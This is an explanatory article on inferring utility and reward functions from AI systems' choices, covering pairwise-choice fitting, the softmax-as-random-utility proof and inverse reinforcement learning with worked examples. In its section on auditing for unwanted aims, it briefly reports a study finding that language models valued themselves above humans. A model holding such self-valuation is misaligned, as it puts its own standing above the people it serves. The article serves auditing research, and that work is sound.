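# Inferring reward and value functions from the behaviour of AI systems, and testing additive and separable forms before using them

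## What it means to infer a value function from behaviour

Inferring a value function from behaviour means using what a system does to estimate a function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is to that system. Economists have long done this with people's choices. Computer scientists call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions and treats them as two approaches to recovering the preferences behind a series of observed decisions. More recently, researchers have applied such methods to AI systems, especially large language models. Training shapes what these systems choose in ways that their developers do not fully specify, so an outsider has to look at a system's behaviour to learn what it favours.

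Suppose a software team lets an AI assistant choose between release plans. The plans differ in two attributes, days until release and test coverage (the share of the program's code that automated tests run). An auditor repeatedly shows the assistant pairs drawn from three plans. One ships in two days with 60% coverage, one in five days with 80%, and one in ten days with 95%. The assistant picks the five-day plan over both others, and the two-day plan over the ten-day plan. The auditor wants to know whether it values speed, coverage, both at some rate of exchange, or something else that happened to vary with them in these plans.

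"Prefers" here means only that the assistant is disposed to choose one plan over another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense for language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*, so they can leave aside whether the models are conscious or feel pleasure.

### Policy, utility, reward and value

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses in each situation. "Between these two plans, take the five-day one 95 times in 100" is part of the assistant's policy. A policy describes behaviour without explaining it. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, it could assign 3 to the five-day plan, 2 to the two-day plan and 1 to the ten-day plan.

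Many systems act over several steps. For these systems, a *reward function* assigns a number to each step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a sequence of steps, usually with later rewards discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value function* gives the return the system can expect from each state (the situation at a given moment) onwards under its policy.

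Suppose the assistant now runs the release itself, starting from untested code. If it ships immediately, it earns a reward of 4 on the first day and loses 3 on the second, when the bug reports arrive. If it writes tests first, it loses 1 on the first day and earns 5 on the second, when a sound version ships.

| Course of action | Reward, day 1 | Reward, day 2 | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
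| Ship at once | 4 | −3 | 4 + 0.9 × (−3) = 1.3 |
| Write tests, then ship | −1 | 5 | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 |

Shipping at once brings the higher immediate reward but the lower return. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that maximising immediate reward can reduce access to future rewards. With γ = 0, only the first day would count, and the assistant would ship. The value of the starting state also depends on the policy. It is 3.5 if the assistant always writes tests, 1.3 if it always ships, and 2.4 if it tosses a coin to decide. Rawat and Rust define value under the best policy recursively, using Bellman's equation. Each action is scored by its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of the current state is the highest of these scores. Here the scores are 1.3 for shipping and 3.5 for writing tests, so the value is 3.5.

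An auditor who infers preferences from actions might see the assistant write tests and conclude that it likes writing them, even though the reward for that step is negative and the assistant takes it only to reach the next step. People also use "value function" more loosely for any function that measures how good something is to a system, which includes utility functions.

### A function that summarises choices

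The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are a *representation* of the assistant's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines a function as representing an agent's preferences when it gives one option at least as high a number as another if and only if the agent likes the first at least as well as the second. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that likes x at least as well as y, and y at least as well as z, also likes x at least as well as z.

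This theorem does not require the numbers to exist anywhere in the system. The assistant could follow a rule with no numbers in it, such as "take the five-day plan if it is offered, otherwise the faster one". The auditor would see the same three choices and write down the same 3, 2 and 1.

People have long disagreed about whether such a function describes anything in the agent's mind. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically regard utilities as psychologically real, while economists regard them as mere representations of preferences. Okasha thinks the first, realist view is better for describing agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that the derived function may not match the agent's actual desires, and that a function of another form may fit its psychology better. They add that inference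 to the best explanation seems to favour the realist view.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers can directly observe the computation that turns a menu of options into a choice in a language model, which they cannot do with a human subject. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that language models form internal structures through which they rank outcomes. That claim needs evidence from inside the network, because a value function could fit the model's choices just as well if no such structure existed.

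### Ordinal and interval scales

The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent only the order of the options. The utilities 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same choices equally well, which is what it means for a scale to be *ordinal*. Averages on an ordinal scale are meaningless, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows. One pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. An even chance between the first two has an average utility of 3, and an even chance between the second two has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but increases the second average to 5, so the comparison reverses without any change in preference.

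An *interval* scale makes differences comparable as well. Luce and Suppes give temperature as their example in *Representational Measurement Theory*. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but the gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 20 and 30, and the two gaps are still equal in Fahrenheit.

To get an interval scale, the auditor needs richer questions, and Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed using gambles. The auditor offers the assistant a choice between the two-day plan for certain and a gamble that yields the five-day plan with probability *p* and the ten-day plan otherwise, and looks for the *p* at which the assistant is indifferent. If *p* is 3/4 and the auditor assigns utility 0 to the ten-day plan and 1 to the five-day plan, the two-day plan gets 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. With 1 and 5 as end points, it would get 4. Any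 two such scales differ only by a positive multiple and a constant (here *u*′ = 4*u* + 1). The calculation makes the substantive assumption that the assistant ranks gambles by their expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

Even an interval scale only supports comparisons of value differences within one agent. Two assistants might give the same answers to every question, including questions about gambles, but the auditor still could not conclude that the difference between two plans matters equally to both, because the zero and unit of each assistant's value function can be set arbitrarily and independently.

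### Data, behavioural model and form

Every inference of this kind combines data with two assumptions. The *behavioural model* links the function to behaviour, for instance by assuming that the system chooses higher-valued options more often. The *form* restricts which functions the auditor considers. For the release plans, it might be "coverage in percentage points, minus a fixed penalty per day". Any penalty between about 4.4 and 6.7 points a day reproduces the order of the three plans, and the answer to the gamble narrows it to about 5.6.

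Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, set out all the parts explicitly. They gave language models (GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout) patient cases on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The data were these decisions and the probability of illness that the model reported in a separate prompt. The behavioural model was a random utility model, in which each option's utility is a fixed part plus noise and the language model chooses the option with the highest total. The form had three parameters: the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. If a model puts the probability of illness at *p*, diagnosing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, ruling out has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN, and deferring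 costs c_defer. Yamin and colleagues then looked for the costs that made the observed decisions most probable. This method can recover only the ratios between the costs, because multiplying all the costs and the noise by the same number changes no choice probability.

We need the reported probabilities to infer how a model weighs its errors. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness when it could have ruled it out. If it believed the probability of illness, *p*, was 0.1, then, noise aside, 0.9 × c_FP was less than 0.1 × c_FN, so it treats a missed illness as more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it believed *p* was 0.5, the same decision implies only that it treats a missed illness as worse than a false alarm. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) makes the general point that an agent's choices do not reveal its preferences unless the observer knows its beliefs.

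Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly for their costs. The reported costs matched 24 to 60% of the models' decisions, depending on the model and the wording, while the fitted costs matched 61 to 82% under the plain prompt. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because they were fitted to agree with the decisions, but the self-reports did badly even without the comparison.

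The data, the behavioural model and the form can each be wrong even when the other two are sound. If the auditor always printed the faster plan first, for example, a habit of picking the first option would look like a preference for speed. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several of their 20 models, and had to randomise the order and estimate the bias separately. Data can also be too uniform. Under the plain prompt, some of the models in the medical study deferred almost every time, so their decisions reveal little about how they weigh the two kinds of diagnostic error.

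The behavioural model fails if the assistant misreads the coverage figures or picks whatever it expects the team's manager to want. The auditor would then record the choices accurately but attribute them to the wrong preferences. A value function with a fixed deduction per day of delay is additive, meaning that it is a sum of one term for each attribute. It implies that a day's delay lowers the value by the same amount at every level of coverage. An additive form therefore cannot represent the preferences of an assistant that prefers less delay only once coverage is adequate.

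### Four uses, each more demanding

How much these failures matter depends on what the auditor does with the function. The least demanding use is to predict further choices of the same kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports utilities fitted to seven language models' pairwise choices among religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. An auditor who only wants to predict choices may not need a utility function. Rawat and Rust point to imitation learning, which learns directly which action goes with which state and does not assume that the actions are optimal.

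Comparing the strength of preferences across systems requires a common unit of value. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to carry out. The models' rankings of question types agreed closely, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. For occupational tasks, grouped by industry, the figure was 0.5 to 0.6. A rank correlation uses only the order, so it is valid on an ordinal scale. But the choices do not supply a common unit, so they cannot show that one model dislikes real-estate work (near the bottom for most of them) twice as much as another does.

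An audit for unwanted aims relies more heavily on the value function. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 23 models over 500 outcomes described in text, and they report cases in which models valued themselves above humans. The models only stated which of two described outcomes they preferred, and their answers had no consequences, a limitation that Wang and colleagues criticise. Such a finding is alarming only if the function also describes the system's choices when they have consequences. To say how much of one good the system would give up for another, the auditor needs a function that has the right form as well as the right ordering of outcomes.

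The most demanding use of the function is as an optimiser's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning often has this purpose, and it can work. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24%. But an optimiser looks for high scores wherever the function has them. At 5.6 points a day, the five-day release plan scores 80 − 28 = 52. A same-day release with 53% coverage scores 53, so an optimiser free to propose its own plans would choose it over the five-day plan. The auditor never asked about anything faster than two days, so the data don't support that score.

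### Whether the systems fit the theory at all

All these methods borrow from rational choice theory. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this theory misdescribes agents, though their argument is mainly about humans. People respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. These errors are systematic, so adding random noise to the behavioural model does not capture them. Some human values may also have no common measure. If so, a person's preferences are incomplete, and assigning a single number to each outcome cannot represent them.

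Language models also make systematic errors, such as position bias. It is harder to tell whether their preferences are incomplete, because an assistant forced to choose between two plans will answer "A" or "B" even if it has no settled ranking of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if preferences are only dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete, since the agent has to choose something.

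An auditor can answer the objection by testing the theory's conditions, which have observable consequences. If the assistant also chose the ten-day plan over the five-day plan, its choices would run in a circle and no utility function could represent them. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes and found that the probability of such a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. A system that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses six indices to measure how closely a model's forced choices conform to the axioms of utility theory and to related restrictions on the probability of each choice.

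Passing the cycle test supports an order and nothing stronger. The standard illustration is a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, here with the Stanford Encyclopedia's figures. Someone draws one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, the safe option pays $2400 whatever the ticket, and the risky option pays $2500 on 33 tickets, $2400 on 66 and nothing on one. In the second choice, one option pays $2400 on 34 tickets and the other $2500 on 33, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the safe $2400 in the first choice and the chance of $2500 in the second. If they maximise expected utility, the first choice implies

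0.34 *u*(2400) > 0.33 *u*(2500) + 0.01 *u*(0),

and the second implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. No utilities for the three prizes satisfy both. Two choices are therefore enough to refute the expected-utility form for such a person, whatever the money is worth to them, and yet their ranking of the four gambles may be perfectly transitive.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of these tests on language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. It recommends treating the results as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. If the team replaces its assistant with a newer version, the auditor has to test again.

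## Fitting a utility function to pairwise choices

The most direct way to recover a utility function from a language model is to ask which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and find numbers that reproduce its answers. Mazeika and colleagues started this line of work in 2025 with 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones. Several later studies used their procedure with small changes.

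### Collecting the choices

An auditor first writes descriptions of the outcomes. The study by Mazeika and colleagues used 500, including "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". Each fitted utility applies to a description as the model interprets it, including any details that interpretation adds. For example, "The team ships in five days with 80% coverage" leaves open whether a customer is waiting, and a model's choices may reflect an assumption that one is.

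The next step is to choose the pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) tested all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, ten times each. A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues used only about 9,000 of them (2*N* log₂ *N* pairs for *N* outcomes). They began with random pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted provisional utilities. Then they repeatedly added pairs whose provisional utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitting after each batch. Asking about the kayak and the asteroid adds little, because almost any model will choose the kayak. For the same number of questions, choosing pairs this way gave more accurate results than choosing them at random.

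Each prompt labels the outcomes A and B and includes the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" with an instruction to reply with one letter. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. The auditor needs a rule for replies that contain no valid letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* leaves them out of the counts and reports their share separately.

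Swapping the order of the options matters because models often give the same letter whichever option comes first. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by repeating a letter. If the auditor pools the two orders, the $3,000 question counts as ten wins for each option. Across a wide range of models, utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better when they were fitted to pooled answers. However, a model that ignored the options would also produce ten wins for each, so the pooled count for a single pair cannot show whether a model is indifferent. GPT-4o's answers at $1,000 and $10,000 show that it was not ignoring the options in this case.

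### From frequencies to utilities

The auditor now has a choice frequency for each pair, such as 15 wins out of 20, and a random utility model turns these frequencies into utilities. In the version that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around a mean μ, following a normal distribution with variance σ². The system chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the utilities of *x* and *y* vary independently, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(*x*) − μ(*y*) and variance σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*). Therefore

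P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a single score *s* instead:

P(*x* over *y*) = exp(*s*(*x*)) / (exp(*s*(*x*)) + exp(*s*(*y*))).

*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models as the probit and logistic cases of one family. They differ in the curve that converts a difference in utility between two options into the probability of choosing one over the other.

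The Bradley–Terry model is easier to fit by hand, because the difference between two scores equals the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the choice probability. Suppose the auditor asks the software team's assistant about each pair of release plans 20 times and gets these answers:

| Comparison | Wins for the first plan | Odds | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day against two-day | 15 of 20 | 3 to 1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
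| Two-day against ten-day | 15 of 20 | 3 to 1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Five-day against ten-day | 18 of 20 | 9 to 1 | ln 9 = 2.20 |

Only differences between scores matter, so the auditor can give the ten-day plan a score of 0. The two-day plan then gets 1.10 and the five-day plan 2.20. These scores are fitted to the first two rows, but they also predict the third exactly, because the odds multiply and 3 × 3 = 9. A Thurstone model with σ = 1 for every plan fits almost as well. Its best-fitting means are 0, 0.93 and 1.85, which predict 14.9, 14.9 and 18.1 wins. Twenty answers per pair are too few to distinguish the two models.

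Real answers rarely fit a set of scores exactly. Suppose the five-day plan had won only 12 of its 20 comparisons with the ten-day plan. The first two rows imply that it scores 2.20 above the ten-day plan, but odds of 12 to 8 imply a difference of only 0.41. No scores fit all three rows, so the auditor chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are the scores at which each plan's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The five-day plan won 27 times, the two-day plan 20 times and the ten-day plan 13 times. Scores of 0.99, 0.49 and 0 match these totals, but they give 12.4, 12.4 and 14.6 expected wins in the three rows, instead of the observed 15, 15 and 12.

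The Thurstone model could not reproduce these frequencies either, even with a separate variance for each plan. Under that model, if one plan beats a second 75% of the time, and the second beats a third 75% of the time, the first must beat the third at least 75% of the time. The assistant's majority choices are transitive, so they give a clear order of plans, but its choice frequencies do not give consistent distances between them.

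### Held-out accuracy and cycles

To test a fitted function, the auditor sets some pairs aside before fitting, then uses the function to predict the model's choices on them. Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0% of held-out pairs. For a simulated respondent that answered "A" or "B" at random, the figure was 50.3%.

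Accuracy was higher in more capable models and had a correlation of about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as coherence emerging with scale, but the correlation does not separate the effect of a model's size from that of better training.

Cycles became rarer along the same axis, falling to less than 1% of triples in the largest models. GPT-4o's rate was somewhat higher, with a log probability of −1.61, or about one triple in 40 if the logarithm is base 10.

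More capable models were also more decisive. On average, GPT-4o chose the same outcome in 90.3% of its answers about a pair. The random respondent, which had no preferences, scored 58.7%. Twenty coin tosses seldom split evenly, and the more common side gets 58.8% on average, so an auditor should read a "confidence" of that size as sampling noise.

These results are good evidence that the larger models' answers follow roughly one order within the list of outcomes, but weaker evidence about anything else. Held-out accuracy doesn't measure how lopsided a choice is. In the altered release example, the fitted scores predict the majority choice in all three rows, for an accuracy of 100%, but miss each frequency by about 13 percentage points. Accuracy also depends on which pairs the auditor holds out, and a list that contains both a kayak and an asteroid impact has many easy pairs. The fit also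 gives each outcome its own free number, without assuming anything about how that number depends on the outcome's attributes. A 501st outcome would therefore have no utility until the auditor asked about it, and the fit doesn't test whether utility is additive.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the networks. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to predict an outcome's fitted mean and variance when the model was given only that outcome. In the smallest model shown, Llama 3.2 1B, the probe predicted choices little better than chance, but in the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, it was nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to choices. Information about the ranking is therefore present before the model compares outcomes. This does not show that the network uses the information to choose, because a network that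 merely encoded how desirable people usually find each outcome could yield much the same result.

### Why sampling from logits is a random utility model

Economists who apply random utility models to people have to assume a distribution for the noise. In a language model, one source of noise is known exactly, because the sampling software adds it. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws a token with probabilities given by the softmax rule:

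P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and τ is the temperature. A temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the token with the highest logit, and a very high temperature spreads it evenly over the vocabulary.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that this rule is exactly a random utility model. In that model, each logit *u*ᵢ has noise added to it, giving *U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + τεᵢ, and the token with the highest total is the output. If the noise terms εᵢ are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that ε falls below *z* is exp(−exp(−*z*)), then the probability that token *i* has the highest total equals its softmax probability.

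The proof starts by holding token *i*'s noise fixed at a value ε. Token *i* beats token *j* if εⱼ is below ε + (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)/τ. Writing *t* for exp(−ε), the Gumbel formula gives this event the probability

exp(−*t* · exp((*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ)/τ)).

Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that *i* beats all its rivals is the product of these expressions, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. It remains to average over ε, which has the density exp(−ε) · exp(−exp(−ε)). With *t* as the variable, the average is

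∫₀^∞ exp(−*Kt*) d*t* = 1/*K*, where *K* = Σⱼ exp((*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ)/τ).

The sum now runs over all tokens, including *i*, whose term comes from the density. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of 1/*K* by exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) gives the softmax rule.

If the auditor considers only the tokens "A" and "B", softmax reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula with scores *u*/τ. At a temperature of 1, a logit gap of 1.10 in favour of "A" makes the model answer "A" 75% of the time, as in the first row of the release table.

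### A logit for "A" is not a value of outcome A

The proof holds for any logits, including those of a model completing the sentence "The capital of France is" or of a network with random weights. That this representation exists is therefore not evidence that a model has preferences about outcomes. It assigns utilities to tokens in one prompt, and these measure how strongly the model tends to write "A" after that prompt.

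Getting from there to the value of an outcome takes a further assumption, which *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* states as

*u*ᵢ(*x*) = κ*V*ᵢ(*x*) + ζ(*x*).

Here *x* is the prompt and *V*ᵢ is the value of the option labelled *i*. The term ζ shifts all the logits in a prompt equally, so it cancels out of any comparison within that prompt. The factor κ converts value into logits. It must be the same in every prompt, because otherwise a logit gap of 2 could represent different value gaps in different prompts.

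Data can show that this assumption fails. If A and B label the same portfolio, their logits should be equal, but many of the 12 models tested put almost all the probability on one letter. The assumption also requires the five-day plan to have the same value whichever plan appears beside it. Logits from a single prompt are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. A cycle can appear only when the auditor compares answers from separate prompts, so only those comparisons test whether the plans have stable values.

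### Logits from open models, repeated answers from closed ones

With an open-weight model, the auditor can read the logits of both labels from a single run. This avoids sampling error and reveals preferences that are too strong for a sample to measure. At a logit gap of 7, the less favoured label has a probability of about 1 in 1,100, so 20 sampled answers will almost always be unanimous. The auditor has to add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Some probability may also fall on tokens that are not labels. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) normalised the probabilities of the possible answers, then fitted a Thurstone model, with σ fixed at 1, to 12,500 comparisons among 500 items.

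Many proprietary models do not expose their logits, so the auditor has to ask the same question repeatedly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered each question between 20 and 50 times. Google's model exposed its first-token probabilities, so a single query was enough for most of the consistency tests. Estimates from repeated answers are imprecise. With 15 wins out of 20, the estimated utility gap, measured in log odds, is 1.10 with a standard error of about 0.52. An answer carries information about the gap in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the model is close to indifferent, and this is the statistical reason for choosing pairs with similar provisional utilities.

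Logits also allow a better correction for position. Suppose the five-day plan's value gives it a lead of 2 logits over the two-day plan, and the label "A" adds 3 logits to whichever plan carries it. The five-day plan is then 5 ahead when it is option A and 1 behind when it is option B. Averaging the two gaps recovers the lead of 2, and *Innate* in effect removes the bias this way. An auditor with only sampled answers would see the five-day plan win 99.3% of the time in one order and 26.9% in the other. Pooling the two orders gives 63.1%, from which a Bradley–Terry fit estimates a gap of only 0.54 logits. Pooling preserves the direction of the preference but understates its strength, and the error grows with the position bias. An auditor who keeps separate counts for the two orders can avoid this error by estimating the bias as an extra term in the fit.

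The derivation covers a single token that the model outputs immediately. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning first, and the letter they then choose depends on the reasoning they sampled. The final logits describe the choice given only that one chain. To estimate how often each outcome wins overall, the auditor has to run the model many times, even if its weights are public.

### What the assumed noise contributes

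The choice frequencies are data, and so is the order of two outcomes that the AI system has compared directly, as long as the majority is clear. The auditor converts these frequencies into distances between fitted utilities by assuming a noise model, and different noise models give different distances. The table shows the distances for various frequencies under each noise model, with equal noise for all outcomes and the distance for a 75% win rate as the unit.

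| Choice frequency | Thurstone gap | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 3.45 | 4.18 |
| 99.9% | 4.58 | 6.29 |

When one option is chosen up to 90% of the time, the choice of model hardly affects the fitted utility gap. At 99.9%, the Bradley–Terry gap is more than a third larger, and 20 answers per pair are too few to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. If one option wins all 20 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry likelihood for that pair keeps rising as the gap grows, so the pair alone sets no upper limit. The size of the fitted gap then depends on comparisons with other options or on a restriction in the fitting software. This affects any calculation that uses the size of utility gaps, such as the exchange rates between human lives that Mazeika and colleagues derived from their fitted utilities.

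The noise also sets the unit of measurement. As with the costs in the medical study, the choices don't determine the overall scale, and fixing σ at 1 picks one of the equivalent versions. If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, its choices show the order of its utilities but not the distances between them. In a language model, the auditor can change the unit by changing the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles every gap in log odds, which turns a 75% preference into a 90% one without altering the network. Mazeika and colleagues found that the mean utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. This shows that the pattern of utilities is stable, but it does not fix the unit, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged.

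This scale also does not have to agree with the one from gambles. The assistant's indifference at *p* = 3/4 put the two-day plan three quarters of the way from the ten-day plan to the five-day plan, while the choice frequencies in the release table put it exactly halfway. Both results could be correct for the same assistant, because gambles measure which risks it accepts for a chance at a better plan, and repeated choices measure how consistently it picks one plan over another.

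## Inferring a reward function from sequences of actions

The method for pairwise choices does not recover rewards from sequences of actions, because a system may take an action only for what it leads to. A random utility model fitted to the assistant's choice between writing tests and shipping at once would put writing tests ahead by 2.2, which is the difference between the two actions' returns, not their immediate rewards. Rawat and Rust call such returns choice-specific values and write them as *Q*(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in state *s*.

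The difference between rewards and *Q* values matters when circumstances change. If the team cancels the project after the first day, testing earns −1 and shipping earns 4, so shipping is better for the assistant. An auditor who knows the rewards can predict this switch, but one who knows only the *Q* values would still expect the assistant to test.

### The problem that Ng and Russell posed

Ng and Russell's problem takes as given the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the discount factor. It also takes *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from a system known as the expert. The task is to find a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, write the classical objective as

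max over *r* of min over π of [ *J*(π_E, *r*) − *J*(π, *r*) ],

where *J*(π, *r*) is the expected return of policy π under reward *r*, and π_E is the expert's policy. For each candidate reward, the inner minimum finds the policy that does best against the expert. The difference can never exceed zero, because π could be the expert's own policy, and it equals zero exactly when no other policy does better. A reward of zero everywhere also reaches this maximum, so the objective needs a further condition.

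Most methods also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, *r*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *w*_dφ_d(*s*, *a*), where each feature φ measures something about a step and the weights *w* are unknown. The return is then a weighted sum of feature totals, which makes the fitting much easier. This form is additive, like the fixed penalty per day of delay. The auditor assumes it before fitting anything and would have to test it separately.

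Suppose the assistant can complete a release by two routes. On the fast route, it merges the code immediately, and the release takes one day and brings four bug reports. On the careful route, it tests the code first, and the release takes three days and brings one bug report. The features are days and bug reports, and there is no discounting, so a route's return is *w*_days × days + *w*_bugs × bug reports.

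### Maximum margin

Abbeel and Ng in 2004, and Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich in 2006, looked for the weights under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Scaling up the weights can increase the margin without limit, so one version caps the length of the weight vector at 1. If the assistant always takes the careful route, its feature totals differ from those of the fast route by (2, −3). The weights that maximize the margin point in the same direction as this difference, with 0.55 for a day and −0.83 for a bug report, and the margin is 3.61.

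Now suppose the assistant takes the fast route in two runs out of ten and the careful route in the rest. If the weights favour either route, always taking that route would score higher than the assistant's mix of the two. The best margin is therefore zero, reached when the weights make the two routes equally good. Practical versions of the method let the assistant score below the best alternative, with a penalty, but they still don't model how often it will do so.

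### Maximum entropy, with one update

Ziebart and colleagues supplied such an account in 2008. In their model, the system takes better routes more often, and the probability of a route τ with feature totals *f*(τ) is

P(τ | *w*) = exp(*w* · *f*(τ)) / *Z*(*w*), where *Z*(*w*) = Σ exp(*w* · *f*(τ′)) over all routes τ′.

Among all the distributions over routes that reproduce the observed feature averages, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. For *N* observed routes, the log-likelihood is

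log *L*(*w*) = Σₙ *w* · *f*(τₙ) − *N* log *Z*(*w*).

Dividing by *N* and differentiating gives the gradient, which is the average features of the observed routes minus the average features that the model predicts. The auditor starts with some weights and repeatedly moves them a small step along this gradient. The table shows one update for ten runs, eight of them careful, with starting weights of zero and a step size of 0.1.

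| | Days | Bug reports |
|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 3 | 1 |
| Fast route | 1 | 4 |
| Average over the ten observed runs | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Model's prediction with both weights at zero | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Gradient (observed minus predicted) | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Weights after one update | 0.06 | −0.09 |

With weights of zero, the model gives each route a probability of one half. After the update, the careful route has a return of 0.09 and the fast route −0.30, so the probability of the careful route rises to 0.60. The next gradient is smaller, (0.41, −0.61). The weights stop changing when the probability reaches the observed 0.8, at 0.21 for a day and −0.32 for a bug report.

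We cannot tell from the ten runs whether delay is good or bad for the assistant. Taken literally, these weights mean that it enjoys delay, but weights of −0.50 and −0.80 predict the same behaviour.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over reward functions. The auditor multiplies a prior distribution over the weights by the likelihood of the demonstrations, then rescales the product to get the posterior distribution.

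In the example of the two routes, suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The data constrain only the gap between the routes' returns, 2*w*_days − 3*w*_bugs. Raising the first weight by 3 and the second by 2 leaves this gap unchanged, so the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior in that direction. The posterior for the weight on a day has a mean of about 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, so an auditor who saw it would not report that the assistant values delay.

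### The same equations in economics

Economists reached nearly the same model from another direction. In 1987 Rust extended McFadden's random utility model of single choices to sequences of choices, a field called dynamic discrete choice. As Rawat and Rust explain, each action's reward has two parts. One is *r*(*s*, *a*), and the other is a shock that the decision maker sees and the economist does not. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule, as they do for a language model's tokens, with *Q*(*s*, *a*) in place of the logits and σ in place of the temperature. The value of a state is then

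*V*(*s*) = σ log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′)/σ).

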